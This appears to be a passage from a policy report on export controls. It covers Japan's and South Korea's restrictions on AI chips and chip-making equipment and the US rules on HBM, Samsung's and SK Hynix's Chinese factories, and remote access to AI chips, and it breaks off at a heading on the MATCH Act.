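The amendment of 28 May 2025 was the first to add AI chips directly to the list. Under METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), a chip is covered if it has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000 and can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting those that contain working memory.

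TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. METI's example is a chip with two processors that each perform 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. A chip of the H100's class performs roughly 1,000 trillion such operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The rule also covers computers that contain a listed chip.

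Because a chip has to meet both conditions, a designer can keep a very powerful one off the list by slowing its connections to other chips. Nvidia did this with the H800, a version of the H100 for China that the United States did not restrict until October 2023. Few AI accelerators are made in Japan, so the new item probably matters most when someone there wants to re-export imported ones.

The equipment that METI added in May 2025 may have more effect. METI created ten new entries for chip-making equipment, including machines for inspecting wafers, measuring overlay and printing by nanoimprint, which presses the pattern into the resist. It also widened an existing entry for dry etchers by lowering the minimum number of separately heated zones in the plate that holds the wafer from 20 to 10.

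One of the new entries covers machines that etch deep holes through silicon. Memory makers need these holes to connect the stacked chips in HBM vertically. The control is therefore likely to affect China's memory makers if they try to produce HBM in quantity, although METI did not add HBM itself to the list.

Some of the new limits closely follow American ones. CISTEC (2026) prints a US item for reference beside Japan's new item on wafer inspection. Both cover machines for wafers of at least 300 millimetres that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less, and both set the same limits for the light source and the electron beam. METI opened the package for comment on 31 January 2025 (CISTEC, *２０２４年度定例のリスト改正等を含むパブリックコメントが開始*, 2025), about two months after the United States greatly expanded its own controls. Japan seems to have copied at least some American specifications while keeping its own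 licensing policy.

The next list change, announced in METI's *輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令が閣議決定されました* (2025), took effect on 14 February 2026. It added modules and equipment that contain field-programmable logic devices, which are chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. Hamamoto explains that these chips already needed a licence when exported on their own, but that exporters could sometimes avoid it by building them into a larger product. Unlike the 2023 change, this one required the cabinet to approve a new category in its table.

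METI took comments on another package of proposed changes until 18 November 2026. Its effect on chip controls looks small. Hamamoto's example from the electronics row is a change to the type of oscilloscope covered, and the proposal does not change the rule on reprogrammable chips.

### Wider checks on unlisted goods

A reform of Japan's catch-all controls took effect on 9 October 2025. METI's *外国為替令等（補完的輸出規制等）の改正の概要について* (2025) lists the two main changes as stricter controls on goods that could contribute to conventional weapons and measures against diversion through trusted countries.

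Before the reform, a company selling unlisted chips to China did not have to check for a link to conventional weapons unless METI sent it a notice. Hamamoto reports that exporters must now check the buyer and the intended use for six categories of goods, including chips and inspection equipment. Deposition and etching machines are not among the six, so a Japanese toolmaker can still sell an unlisted etcher to a Chinese factory without these checks unless METI intervenes.

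METI intervenes by notifying the exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. METI (2025) says it will grant the licence only once the concern about weapons has gone. This comes close to a presumption of denial for that sale. If METI accepted the American argument that advanced chips support weapons programmes, it might be able to stop sales of unlisted equipment to chosen factories without a new law.

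METI also enlarged its end-user list, which now has 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, 87 more than before. For the first time, some are listed because of conventional weapons, which makes the list more useful against companies that supply China's armed forces. Unlike the US Entity List, it still requires a connection with weapons, so an organisation can't be listed only for its ability in AI or chip-making.

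Another reform requires companies to report to METI before they transfer know-how for certain important technologies. CISTEC's *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2025) explains that a government can tighten controls on goods when a military use comes to light, but has much less control over technology that a company has already handed over. In August 2026 METI extended the reporting duty to more technologies, including one for making gallium nitride wafers. Advance reporting gives METI a chance to object before a transfer, but it falls far short of the US restrictions on what citizens may do for Chinese chip factories.

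### Photoresist and other materials

METI added no photoresists to its control list between July 2023 and February 2026. Advanced grades were already on the list, which is why METI could require individual licences for them in 2019. In 2025 it made specific bulk licences easier to get for some photoresists, mask blanks and masks, according to METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025).

METI added a few other materials and components. The 2023 rule included EUV pellicles, and the 2025 amendment added EUV masks and unusually pure isotopes of silicon and germanium, which are useful for quantum computers. METI has not extended its list to older photoresists, whose loss would hurt Chinese factories most.

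## South Korea's own controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment

South Korea has been slower than Japan to restrict chip-making equipment. In July 2026 its government proposed adding to its export control list, which is meant to protect security, many of the machines that Japan had listed three years earlier. It also proposed a stricter rule on AI chips than Japan's. Separate laws on industrial know-how, meant mainly to protect Korea's industrial lead, can stop a Korean company from sharing a manufacturing process even when nobody suspects a military use.

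### Licences for strategic items

Under the Foreign Trade Act, exporters need a licence for "strategic items", which are goods and technology with possible uses in weapons. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (MOTIR) lists them in a regulation, the Public Notice on Export and Import of Strategic Items. According to Chambers' *International Trade 2026* (2025), a legal guide, officials generally grant licences only for peaceful uses. MOTIR can amend the notice on its own, so it can act about as fast as METI. For the July 2026 proposal, it allowed 30 days for comments and planned for the change to take effect seven weeks after the announcement.

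The notice puts 29 trusted destinations in Category A, including the United States and Japan but not China. Exporters to other destinations must check the buyer and the intended use more closely. Companies with good internal checks get a simpler review. Semes, a Samsung subsidiary that makes chip equipment, earned an AA rating under this scheme, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semes Designated as a Voluntary Compliance Trade Operator for Strategic Materials*.

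South Korea also has catch-all controls, but it has aimed them mostly at Russia. MOTIR keeps a list of ordinary goods that need a "situational permission" for certain destinations because a buyer might divert them to weapons programmes. The list grew from 57 items in 2022 to 1,402, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Sanctions 2025*, report that two notices in 2024 added 925 of them. The official form for checking whether the list applies offers five destinations: Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. MOTIR could presumably add China and a list of chip-making parts just as quickly if the government wanted to.

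The minister can also designate as a "restricted end-user" anyone whose trade deserves closer scrutiny for national security reasons, and exporters then need a licence to deal with them, according to Chambers. Japan's end-user list requires a connection with weapons, so South Korea seems to have the better legal basis for restricting a Chinese AI company. But in early 2025, CSIS found no public sign that South Korea had used the power this way.

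### Laws that keep know-how in Korea

The main law on know-how is the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. It protects "national core technology" in 13 sectors, including 11 categories of chip technology. A company needs the minister's approval to export such a technology if it was developed with government research money, but only has to notify the ministry first if the company paid for the research itself.

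A newer set of rules covers "national high-tech strategic technology", with eight categories for chips. Under these rules, the exporter needs approval regardless of who paid for the research. The table compares the three regimes, using the penalties Chambers lists.

| Regime | What the exporter needs | Penalty for a deliberate breach |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic items | A licence | Up to 7 years in prison, or a fine of up to 5 times the value of the goods |
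| National core technology | Approval if the state funded the research, otherwise notification | At least 3 years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won |
| National high-tech strategic technology | Approval | Up to 20 years in prison, or a fine of up to 2 billion won |

The meaning of "deliberate" varies between rows. For strategic items, the exporter must have intended to help weapons or other controlled items spread. For the two kinds of technology, the person need only have known or intended that someone would use the technology abroad. South Korea can therefore punish an engineer who sells a memory process to a foreign competitor more harshly than a trader who knowingly sells controlled goods to a weapons programme.

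The criteria for choosing strategic technologies also show the laws' economic purpose, since the minister considers growth potential, exports and jobs as well as national security. The rules on know-how apply even to allies, so a Korean company would need approval to license a state-funded memory process to an American firm, just as it would for a Chinese one. A rule meant to slow AI in general would also restrict allies, but these laws let Korean factories use the technology as much as they like. The laws are meant to keep Korea ahead, so the government has little reason to slow down Korean firms.

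The know-how laws may still do more than the export list to hold back Chinese memory makers. A company like CXMT needs to learn how to mass-produce HBM, and much of that knowledge is in the heads and files of people at Samsung and SK Hynix. But selling a finished HBM stack does not count as exporting the technology used to make it, so these laws would not stop Samsung from supplying Chinese AI developers.

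Courts have often been lenient with people who export strategic items illegally. Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026) found that judges frequently impose suspended sentences or fines, even in large cases. The public seems to want harsher punishment for technology leaks, which had overwhelming support in a survey released by the Korea Employers Federation in July 2026 (Chen, *South Koreans back tougher penalties for technology leak cases*, 2026). The federation has an obvious interest in that result, but no organised group in South Korea is likely to argue for weaker penalties.

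### American pressure and the February 2025 additions

Japan agreed to restrict equipment sales within months of the American request, while South Korea hesitated. Fortune (2024) reported that American officials wanted South Korea to restrict equipment and technology for making logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres and DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometres. These limits were close to those the United States had set in October 2022.

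On 5 September 2024 the United States introduced licence requirements for quantum computers, advanced chip-making tools, metal 3D printers and technology for gate-all-around transistors. It exempted exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave its allies an incentive to adopt them. South Korea was not on the list of exempt countries. Asia Business Daily's *US Quantum Computing and Next-Generation Semiconductor Export Controls* reported that the country was still considering whether to join the equipment controls.

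Because South Korea was not exempt, Korean buyers probably faced some delays and paperwork, which put them at a disadvantage to rivals in exempt countries, but they probably lost few purchases. The United States applied a presumption of approval to exports to South Korea and a presumption of denial to exports to China, so Korean firms could still expect to get the goods.

On 28 February 2025 the ministry added 21 items to its list, including quantum computers and 3D printing equipment. The American rule also covered both. Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists 53 affected products. Kim and colleagues tie the additions to international regimes such as Wassenaar, while Chambers also notes that many countries already had similar controls. The two explanations are compatible, because governments that could not get Russia's consent at Wassenaar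 were adding the same items to their national lists.

### The July 2026 proposal

On 13 July 2026, MOTIR announced a much larger change to its chip controls, planned to take effect on 1 September. *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a client note from the Seoul law firm BKL, gives the fullest English account. It was published four weeks before the planned date.

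It is unclear whether the amendment took effect on time, or whether MOTIR changed it after the comment period, so the limits below are the proposed ones. Yoon & Yang published a warning to exporters on 4 September that discusses newly listed items in general but does not mention this change. That is weak evidence of a delay, because the warning is mainly about enforcement.

The official reason for the amendment is coordination with international control regimes and similar forms of cooperation. Like the explanation for Japan's 2023 rule, it does not single out China. The chip and equipment entries look more like the lists that the United States and its allies adopted by themselves than like anything agreed under Wassenaar. American pressure is a plausible cause, though the two-year gap after the 2024 request suggests it was not enough to make Seoul act quickly.

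### Counting a chip's performance

The notice gives each item a code. The first digit shows the field, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter A marks finished goods and components, while B marks equipment for making or testing them.

The older entry for AI chips, 3A903, sets the same two conditions as Japan's 2025 rule: a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000 and a data transfer rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The proposed replacement, 3A501.a.16, keeps only the TPP condition. Computers and other assemblies containing a listed chip would come under another new code, 4A507.

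Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 15,824. Using 8-bit operations gives practically the same result, because the chip does about twice as many of them a second. The table also includes Nvidia's older A100, its H800 for China, and RNGD, an accelerator from the South Korean company FuriosaAI.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Data exchange with other chips (GB per second) | Caught by 3A903? | Caught by 3A501.a.16? |
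|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | No | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 256 | 4,096 | 128 | No | No |

These results assume that South Korea counts operations as the United States does. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high, which applies when half of the numbers in a calculation are zero and the chip can skip them. American rules ignore that rate. If South Korea used the higher rate, the A100's TPP would be 9,984, and the new entry would cover the chip.

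Of these four chips, only the H800 changes status, because its slower connections keep it out of the older entry. BKL warns that chip companies will find it harder to avoid the controls by slowing the connections between chips.

The A100 would remain outside the list, although the United States set a limit of 4,800 in 2022 specifically to cover it. Three A100s can do nearly as much arithmetic as one H100, and they have fast connections for working together. A Chinese developer could therefore train a large model on chips that South Korea does not list, though it would need more chips and more electricity. Nvidia's H20, which was designed for China, has a TPP of only about 2,400 but a lot of fast HBM, which makes it good at running trained models. A limit based on TPP alone takes no account of memory, even though memory is South Korea's main contribution to AI chips.

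The new entry could matter most for South Korea's own chip designers. Rebellions, a competitor of FuriosaAI, rates its Rebel-Quad accelerator at about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so it would need a licence regardless of how fast its connections were. Samsung makes the chip in South Korea, whereas Nvidia's accelerators mostly come from Taiwan, so the rule would affect Nvidia's chips mainly when someone in South Korea tried to resell them abroad.

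Under the proposal, exporters who came to doubt a buyer's identity or intended use after getting a licence would have to stop shipments and consult the authorities, even if they had completed the sale. They would also have to consult the authorities before agreeing to a resale abroad. BKL expects little practical change, because exporters already had to sign an undertaking with much the same duties.

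### The added equipment

The proposal moves the existing entries for chip-making equipment from codes 3B901–3B904 to 3B501–3B504 and adds the following machines and parts, according to BKL:

| Use | Added items |
|---|---|
| Growing crystal layers | Machines that grow silicon or silicon-germanium on a wafer |
| Lithography | Lithography machines that an older entry does not cover; pellicles for EUV masks |
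| Depositing metals | Machines that plate cobalt or fill gaps with it; machines that fill holes with tungsten from the bottom up; machines that deposit ruthenium from metal-organic chemicals |
| Depositing other films | Atomic layer deposition machines, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time; plasma machines that fill deep gaps under 25 nanometres wide without leaving voids |
| Combining several steps | Machines that keep a wafer in a vacuum or inert gas as it moves between chambers; machines that form metal contacts in several steps within one chamber |

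Most of these help factories make smaller transistors or connect them with finer wiring. Gate-all-around transistors, for example, start as alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium.

EUV pellicles and ruthenium deposition machines have been on Japan's list since July 2023. Japan also restricted some etching, cleaning and inspection machines in 2023, but BKL names no machines of these types among South Korea's main additions. None of the main changes concerns HBM either, so any limit on Korean HBM sales to China would still have to come from elsewhere, such as the US Foreign Direct Product Rule.

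The deposition entries would affect Korean toolmakers most directly. Wonik IPS, Eugene Technology and TES all make deposition machines, and China is an obvious market for them as its chipmakers expand. South Korea does not make advanced lithography machines, so the lithography entry would apply mainly to foreign-made machines leaving the country. For instance, Samsung would probably need a Korean licence, as well as any American permission required, to move a listed machine from a factory in South Korea to its factory in China.

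Like Japan's 2023 rule, the proposal would still let a toolmaker sell an unlisted machine to a factory making advanced chips unless officials intervened under their catch-all powers. Meeting the 2024 American request would have closed this gap.

### Enforcement and delays

South Korea has started to look harder for illegal exports. Yoon & Yang report that customs officers found trade-security violations worth 770.3 billion won between January and May 2026, more than in all of 2025. Illegal exports of strategic items accounted for 243 billion won. Some of the increase may be due to more investigators, because the customs service set up a task force in February 2025 and a permanent investigation division a year later. The figures cover all kinds of goods, so they do not show how much of the illegal trade involved chips.

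Legal exporters have complained too. After the United States expanded its equipment rules in December 2024, Korean toolmakers asked their government to take a more active role, according to Asia Business Daily's *'US Export Control Emergency'*. In April 2026 the ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with companies in chips, AI and quantum technology. ETNews reported that the ministry wanted to raise the companies' concerns in international negotiations and reflect them in changes to its own rules.

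The most specific claims about the burden of the Korean controls come from *Çip ihracatında izin krizi* (Oral, 2026), a 15 September article in a Turkish business newspaper. It reported that some export permits for chip equipment now took more than two months instead of a few days, and that companies were redesigning products to get around the restrictions, which raised their costs by up to 20%. Both figures are worst cases from a single article, so they are a poor guide to what a typical exporter faces.

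The delays are also weak evidence of whether the July proposal is in force. An exporter who had already waited two months by mid-September must have applied by mid-July, when the older list was still in effect. The delays therefore probably began under earlier rules, perhaps because officials were checking applications more strictly.

A two-month wait should hurt a Chinese chipmaker less than Japan's five-week delay threatened to hurt Korean factories in 2019, because a factory can order machines well in advance. The redesigns may matter more in the long run. If a toolmaker changes a machine so it falls just outside the list, the Chinese buyer still gets a machine, though probably a less capable or more expensive one.

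## US rules on Samsung and SK Hynix

South Korea's proposed list changes do not appear to cover HBM, but since 31 December 2024 Samsung and SK Hynix have needed a US licence to sell it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issues these licences and also decides which American machines the two companies may install in their Chinese factories. BIS therefore has more say than Seoul over how much Korean memory reaches Chinese AI developers.

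### The December 2024 rule on HBM

The limit in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applies to a stack's memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A stack needs a licence for China if the result is above 2. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. Approximate figures for typical products show how far HBM is from other fast memory:

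| Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Area (mm²) | Density | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 chip, for graphics cards | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | Not covered |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Covered, but an exception may apply |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | Covered, with no exception |

BIS chose density because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

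The exception applies only to stacks with a density below 3.3, and only when a company from the United States or an allied country sends them to a packaging site that such a company owns. The sender must also track the stacks that go to the site and come back.

The rule covers memory made in Korea through the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which applies if a factory's major equipment is a product of US technology. A South Korean trade official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls* expected the FDPR to apply because chipmakers around the world rely on American technology, software and key equipment.

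BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese buyers, including their subsidiaries in other countries. It applies a presumption of approval when the recipient in China belongs to a company from a country not under a US arms embargo. Samsung could therefore probably still get permission to send HBM to a plant it owns in China.

This rule does not cover HBM that is already in the same package as a processor. The limits on AI chips apply to the whole package instead, as long as its main function is processing. The memory rule therefore mainly affects Chinese companies that design their own accelerators and need separate HBM stacks to put in them. BIS said the aim was to slow China's attempts to "indigenize advanced AI chip production", which makes this a rival-directed control.

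BIS also made it harder for Chinese firms to produce HBM themselves. Its restrictions on supplying advanced factories had covered those making DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, but a factory could stay above that limit and still pack in more memory by stacking chips. The new definition covers DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre across all the layers in a stack.

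The same package extended the FDPR to more foreign-made chip-making equipment but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea was not exempt because its own equipment controls were weaker. Its trade ministry expected little harm because few Korean companies made the affected machines. South Korea's July 2026 proposal might eventually help it qualify for an exemption, since BIS also waives the licence requirement for some equipment from countries with equivalent controls.

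### Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. In a 2023 interview, *How South Korea sees technology competition with China and export controls*, Solís and Sheen put each company's investment in Chinese factories at more than $30 billion. Flash memory, also called NAND, keeps data when the power is off. AI data centres use a lot of it for storage, though it is less of a bottleneck for AI than HBM.

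The October 2022 controls threatened these factories because they depend on American machines. BIS first exempted the two companies for a year, then used validated end user (VEU) status, which lets an approved factory receive listed equipment under one general authorisation. BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) announced an updated list of equipment for the two companies in October 2023. A VEU factory could use the equipment only for civilian purposes, and had to get US approval for its customers, follow rules to protect the technology, and report regularly.

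This arrangement lasted just over two years. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) appeared on 2 September and took effect 120 days later, on 31 December. It removed three Korean-owned plants from the programme, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. One was the Dalian plant, which SK Hynix had bought from Intel.

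The stated reason was partly commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, wanted to close loopholes that put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage", according to The Korea Times' *US to make it harder for SK hynix, Samsung to make chips*. The Commerce Department also said it did not intend to license capacity expansions or technology upgrades at the plants. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the decision selfish.

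BIS then issued annual licences for 2026. American officials had earlier suggested a "site licence", under which a company would list the types and amounts of equipment it needed for the year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools*. This avoids thousands of separate applications, but the company must predict its needs. If a machine breaks down, the factory may have to wait for permission to replace it.

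*SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that the annual licences also limit quantities. The table compares these licences with VEU status and the conditions on US chip subsidies.

| Rule | Keeping the factory running | Upgrading its technology | Adding capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEU status, until the end of 2025 | General authorisation | Only with equipment on the approved list | Only with equipment on the approved list |
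| Annual licence for 2026 | Allowed within quantity limits | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| US subsidy condition, as proposed in March 2023 | No limit | No limit | Less than 5% over ten years |

### The dispute over Dalian

Maintenance is hard to distinguish from expansion in practice. SK Hynix wants to install machines in an empty cleanroom at Dalian. Nam reports that the company describes this as using space it already has, while American officials see a possible expansion or upgrade.

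SK Hynix tied its request to an investment in the United States. Its American subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory factories in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time. It wanted higher output and more advanced production at Dalian to help pay for them. 凤凰网's *美国推迟SK海力士大连工厂设备出口许可 纽约450亿美元建厂计划遇阻* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, said Solidigm executives had met Commerce officials almost ten times since late August. The officials seemed excited about the New York project, but in late October Kessler still opposed sending more American equipment to China for upgrades or expansion.

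SK Hynix also needed the US Treasury to waive its restrictions on investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting to see what Commerce did. In separate talks, the company was seeking a 2027 licence for the equipment that Dalian needs just to keep operating. Those talks were still under way in early November, less than two months before the 2026 licence was due to expire.

In early December Solidigm gave up the New York site, though it is still looking at other sites around the world. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) reports that BIS had still not granted the extra licences on 4 December, but a person familiar with the matter also blamed a slowdown in the flash memory market. A US tax credit was also due to expire at the end of the year, so the licence dispute was probably one of several causes.

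SK Hynix owns the Dalian plant, so refusing to allow advanced machines there does not directly keep them from a Chinese company. One reason to refuse anyway is that engineers could take what they learn there to a Chinese rival. Another is that China could seize the plant in a crisis. But if Korean-owned plants in China fall behind, Chinese buyers may turn to Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese flash memory maker that is already putting pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix. Congress has considered treating such plants more leniently, through an exemption for foreign-owned factories proposed in the MATCH Act.

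### Limits attached to US subsidies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. Under conditions the US government proposed in March 2023, a company that took the money could not raise its production capacity in China by 5% or more over ten years. Solís and Sheen describe Korean chipmakers as relieved, because the conditions allowed some growth and did not restrict technology upgrades. Samsung had reportedly hesitated to apply because it feared having to stop upgrading its Chinese factories.

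The 5% limit covers the whole decade, so a plant that starts at 100,000 wafers a month must stay below 105,000 throughout. It could still get more memory out of each wafer by adopting a newer process, but that would require American equipment, and the annual licences now rule out such upgrades.

The subsidy conditions and the annual licences are the closest thing to production controls that either Korean company now faces, but they apply only to particular factories. SK Hynix can install in South Korea the machines it cannot send to Dalian, and the subsidies are meant to increase output in the United States. A general slowdown rule would need to set similar limits on factories in all these countries, and to cover HBM and processors before flash memory.

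The limits could still reduce world output for a while if a company cannot quickly build elsewhere. SK Hynix is adding less flash memory capacity than it had planned, because neither the Dalian expansion nor the New York factories are going ahead for now. This is an accidental effect of a policy aimed at China, and the weak market might have delayed the factories anyway.

### The November 2026 rule

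A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 concerns computing services and logic chips more than memory. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the AI chips they cannot import.

A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to obtain advanced AI chips if it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

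A Korean data centre that already sells more than this to Chinese customers has 90 days to get a licence. A Chinese developer can still do substantial training below the threshold. Under the assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek-R1, 760 H100-class chips could complete that model's training run in about four months.

The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to divert them to China. American companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, but Korean companies are not. *South Korea's AI hub hopes rise* (Lee, 2026) suggests that customers might move to data centres in South Korea instead, though a shortage of electricity and Korean firms' investments in the five countries could limit the benefit. Such a move would change where AI computing happens but do little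 to slow its growth.

Samsung's business of making processors for other companies faces a different problem. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), factories and packaging firms must treat certain logic chips as restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that this presumption covers chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre processes or better. There were three ways to overcome it:

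- The chip's designer has American approval or authorisation.
- The factory that makes the chip verifies it.
- An approved packaging firm verifies that the finished chip has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

The list of 24 approved packaging firms includes six from South Korea: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Small chip designers without American approval had relied on such firms to get their products out quickly. The new rule leaves only the first option for designers that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Russia, another country of concern or one of the five newly restricted countries.

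BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell firms in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a designer could divide a similar chip into three parts that each fall below 30 billion. But honest designers in Singapore or Malaysia now need American approval as well, so Samsung and the Korean packaging firms may lose some orders. BIS (2026) had earlier moved designers' application deadline to 31 December 2026, and those who apply in time may count as authorised for 180 days.

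The new requirement on data centres does not apply to separate HBM stacks, so the December 2024 rule remains the main limit on Korean memory. The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the US government never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the FDPR for advanced computing.

### Korean exports after October 2022

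The best estimate of what US controls have cost South Korea comes from Kim and Cho, in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, a study in the KDI Journal of Economic Policy. The two researchers, from a South Korean government think tank, used monthly export figures from January 2018 to March 2024. The figures divide goods into detailed 10-digit customs codes, which Kim and Cho matched to the products on the American control list. They then estimated an equation of this form:

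ln(exports) = β₀ + β₁D₂₀₂₀ + β₂D₂₀₂₂ + β₃D₂₀₂₃ + fixed effects + error

D₂₀₂₂ is 1 for a controlled product sent to China or Hong Kong after October 2022, and 0 otherwise. The other two variables work the same way for the American rules of 2020 and 2023. The fixed effects control for lasting differences in how much of each product each country buys, changes in worldwide demand for each product, and monthly changes in each country's total purchases. The coefficients therefore measure the change in controlled exports to China relative to other exports. A coefficient β means a change of e^β − 1, so the estimate of −0.147 for all chips is a fall of 13.7%.

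| Korean exports to China and Hong Kong | Estimated change after October 2022 |
|---|---|
| All chips, by value | −13.7% |
| Memory, by value | −31.9% |
| Memory, price per unit | −34.6% |
| Memory, quantity | No significant change |
| Discrete devices, by value | −26% |
| Parts for discrete devices, by value | −43% |

Kim and Cho found no significant effect of the 2020 or 2023 rules on the value of total chip exports. They conclude that the October 2022 controls pushed Korean companies towards selling cheaper memory to China, in similar quantities.

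However, the October 2022 rules mainly restricted AI processors and chip-making equipment, and BIS did not add HBM to its entry for advanced AI chips until December 2024, so Samsung and SK Hynix had little need to switch to cheaper memory to avoid a ban. The controls could have worked indirectly, because a Chinese company that cannot get AI processors has less use for the memory that goes with them. But the steep fall in exports of parts for discrete devices, which are simple components such as single transistors, suggests a broader cause.

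China's economy is one possible explanation. Solís and Sheen attribute much of the Korean chipmakers' losses in 2022 to China's Covid lockdowns. The fixed effects should account for a slump that hit all of China's imports equally, but not one that hit memory harder. Chinese memory makers were also growing. Kim and Cho acknowledge that companies may have moved production in response to the controls.

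The AI boom could also have produced part of the result. From 2023, Korean companies sold growing amounts of expensive HBM, much of it for accelerators assembled in Taiwan. If HBM shares a customs code with cheaper memory, these sales would have raised the average price of exports to destinations other than China. Exports to China would then look worse by comparison even if they had not changed.

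The study also has few uncontrolled products for comparison because about 92% of South Korea's chip exports to China and Hong Kong matched an American control code. When Kim and Cho ignored the codes, the estimated fall became smaller for memory but larger for chips as a whole. The fall in memory exports to China was probably real, but the study cannot show how much of it the controls caused. Its data end nine months before the HBM rule took effect.

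### Seoul's caution

The South Korean government has neither strongly endorsed these rules nor tried to defy them. In December 2024 the trade ministry said the United States had made the HBM rule on its own for security reasons, after close consultation with Seoul. It said companies could limit the damage by switching to forms of export the rule allowed. When BIS announced the end of VEU status in 2025, the ministry stressed that the factories in China mattered to the world's chip supply and promised to keep working with Washington to protect Korean companies.

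The economic case for caution is strong. In the 2023 interview, Sheen, a professor at Seoul National University, said that China and Hong Kong bought over 60% of South Korea's chip exports, compared with 7.7% for the United States. Kim and Cho put the Chinese share of memory exports at about 72% in 2022. China had also punished South Korea economically for hosting an American missile-defence system, so Korean officials had reason to expect retaliation.

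In the Asia Times opinion article *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) adds that the United States is imposing costs on the companies whose investment it wants. The failed New York project supports this, although the weak market makes it an imperfect example. China's state-run Global Times has used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

South Korea also has its own interest in slowing China's chip industry. Sheen pointed out that Korean firms increasingly compete with Chinese ones, and that American controls might help them in the long run. Caution also gives Seoul less freedom than it seems to, because the US foreign direct product rule applies whether or not Seoul agrees. Because South Korea moved slowly on equipment controls, it missed the exemption that Japan received.

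The case for caution is weakest for HBM. Samsung has already sold its 2027 output, so it loses little by not selling to China, and a Korean licence requirement would cost almost nothing while the American one remains. The Korean requirement would matter if a future US administration let Samsung and SK Hynix sell HBM to Chinese accelerator makers, perhaps as part of a trade deal. South Korea would then need its own control to stop those sales.

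## The MATCH Act: a US bill to make allies adopt the same controls

Existing US rules restrict Korean memory directly, but they leave much of Japan's trade in chip-making equipment to Japanese officials. The proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies a deadline for adopting controls as strict as the American ones. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' exports. On 8 December 2026, the MATCH Act appeared in the text of the annual US defence bill, but it was not yet law.

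### From review to US jurisdiction

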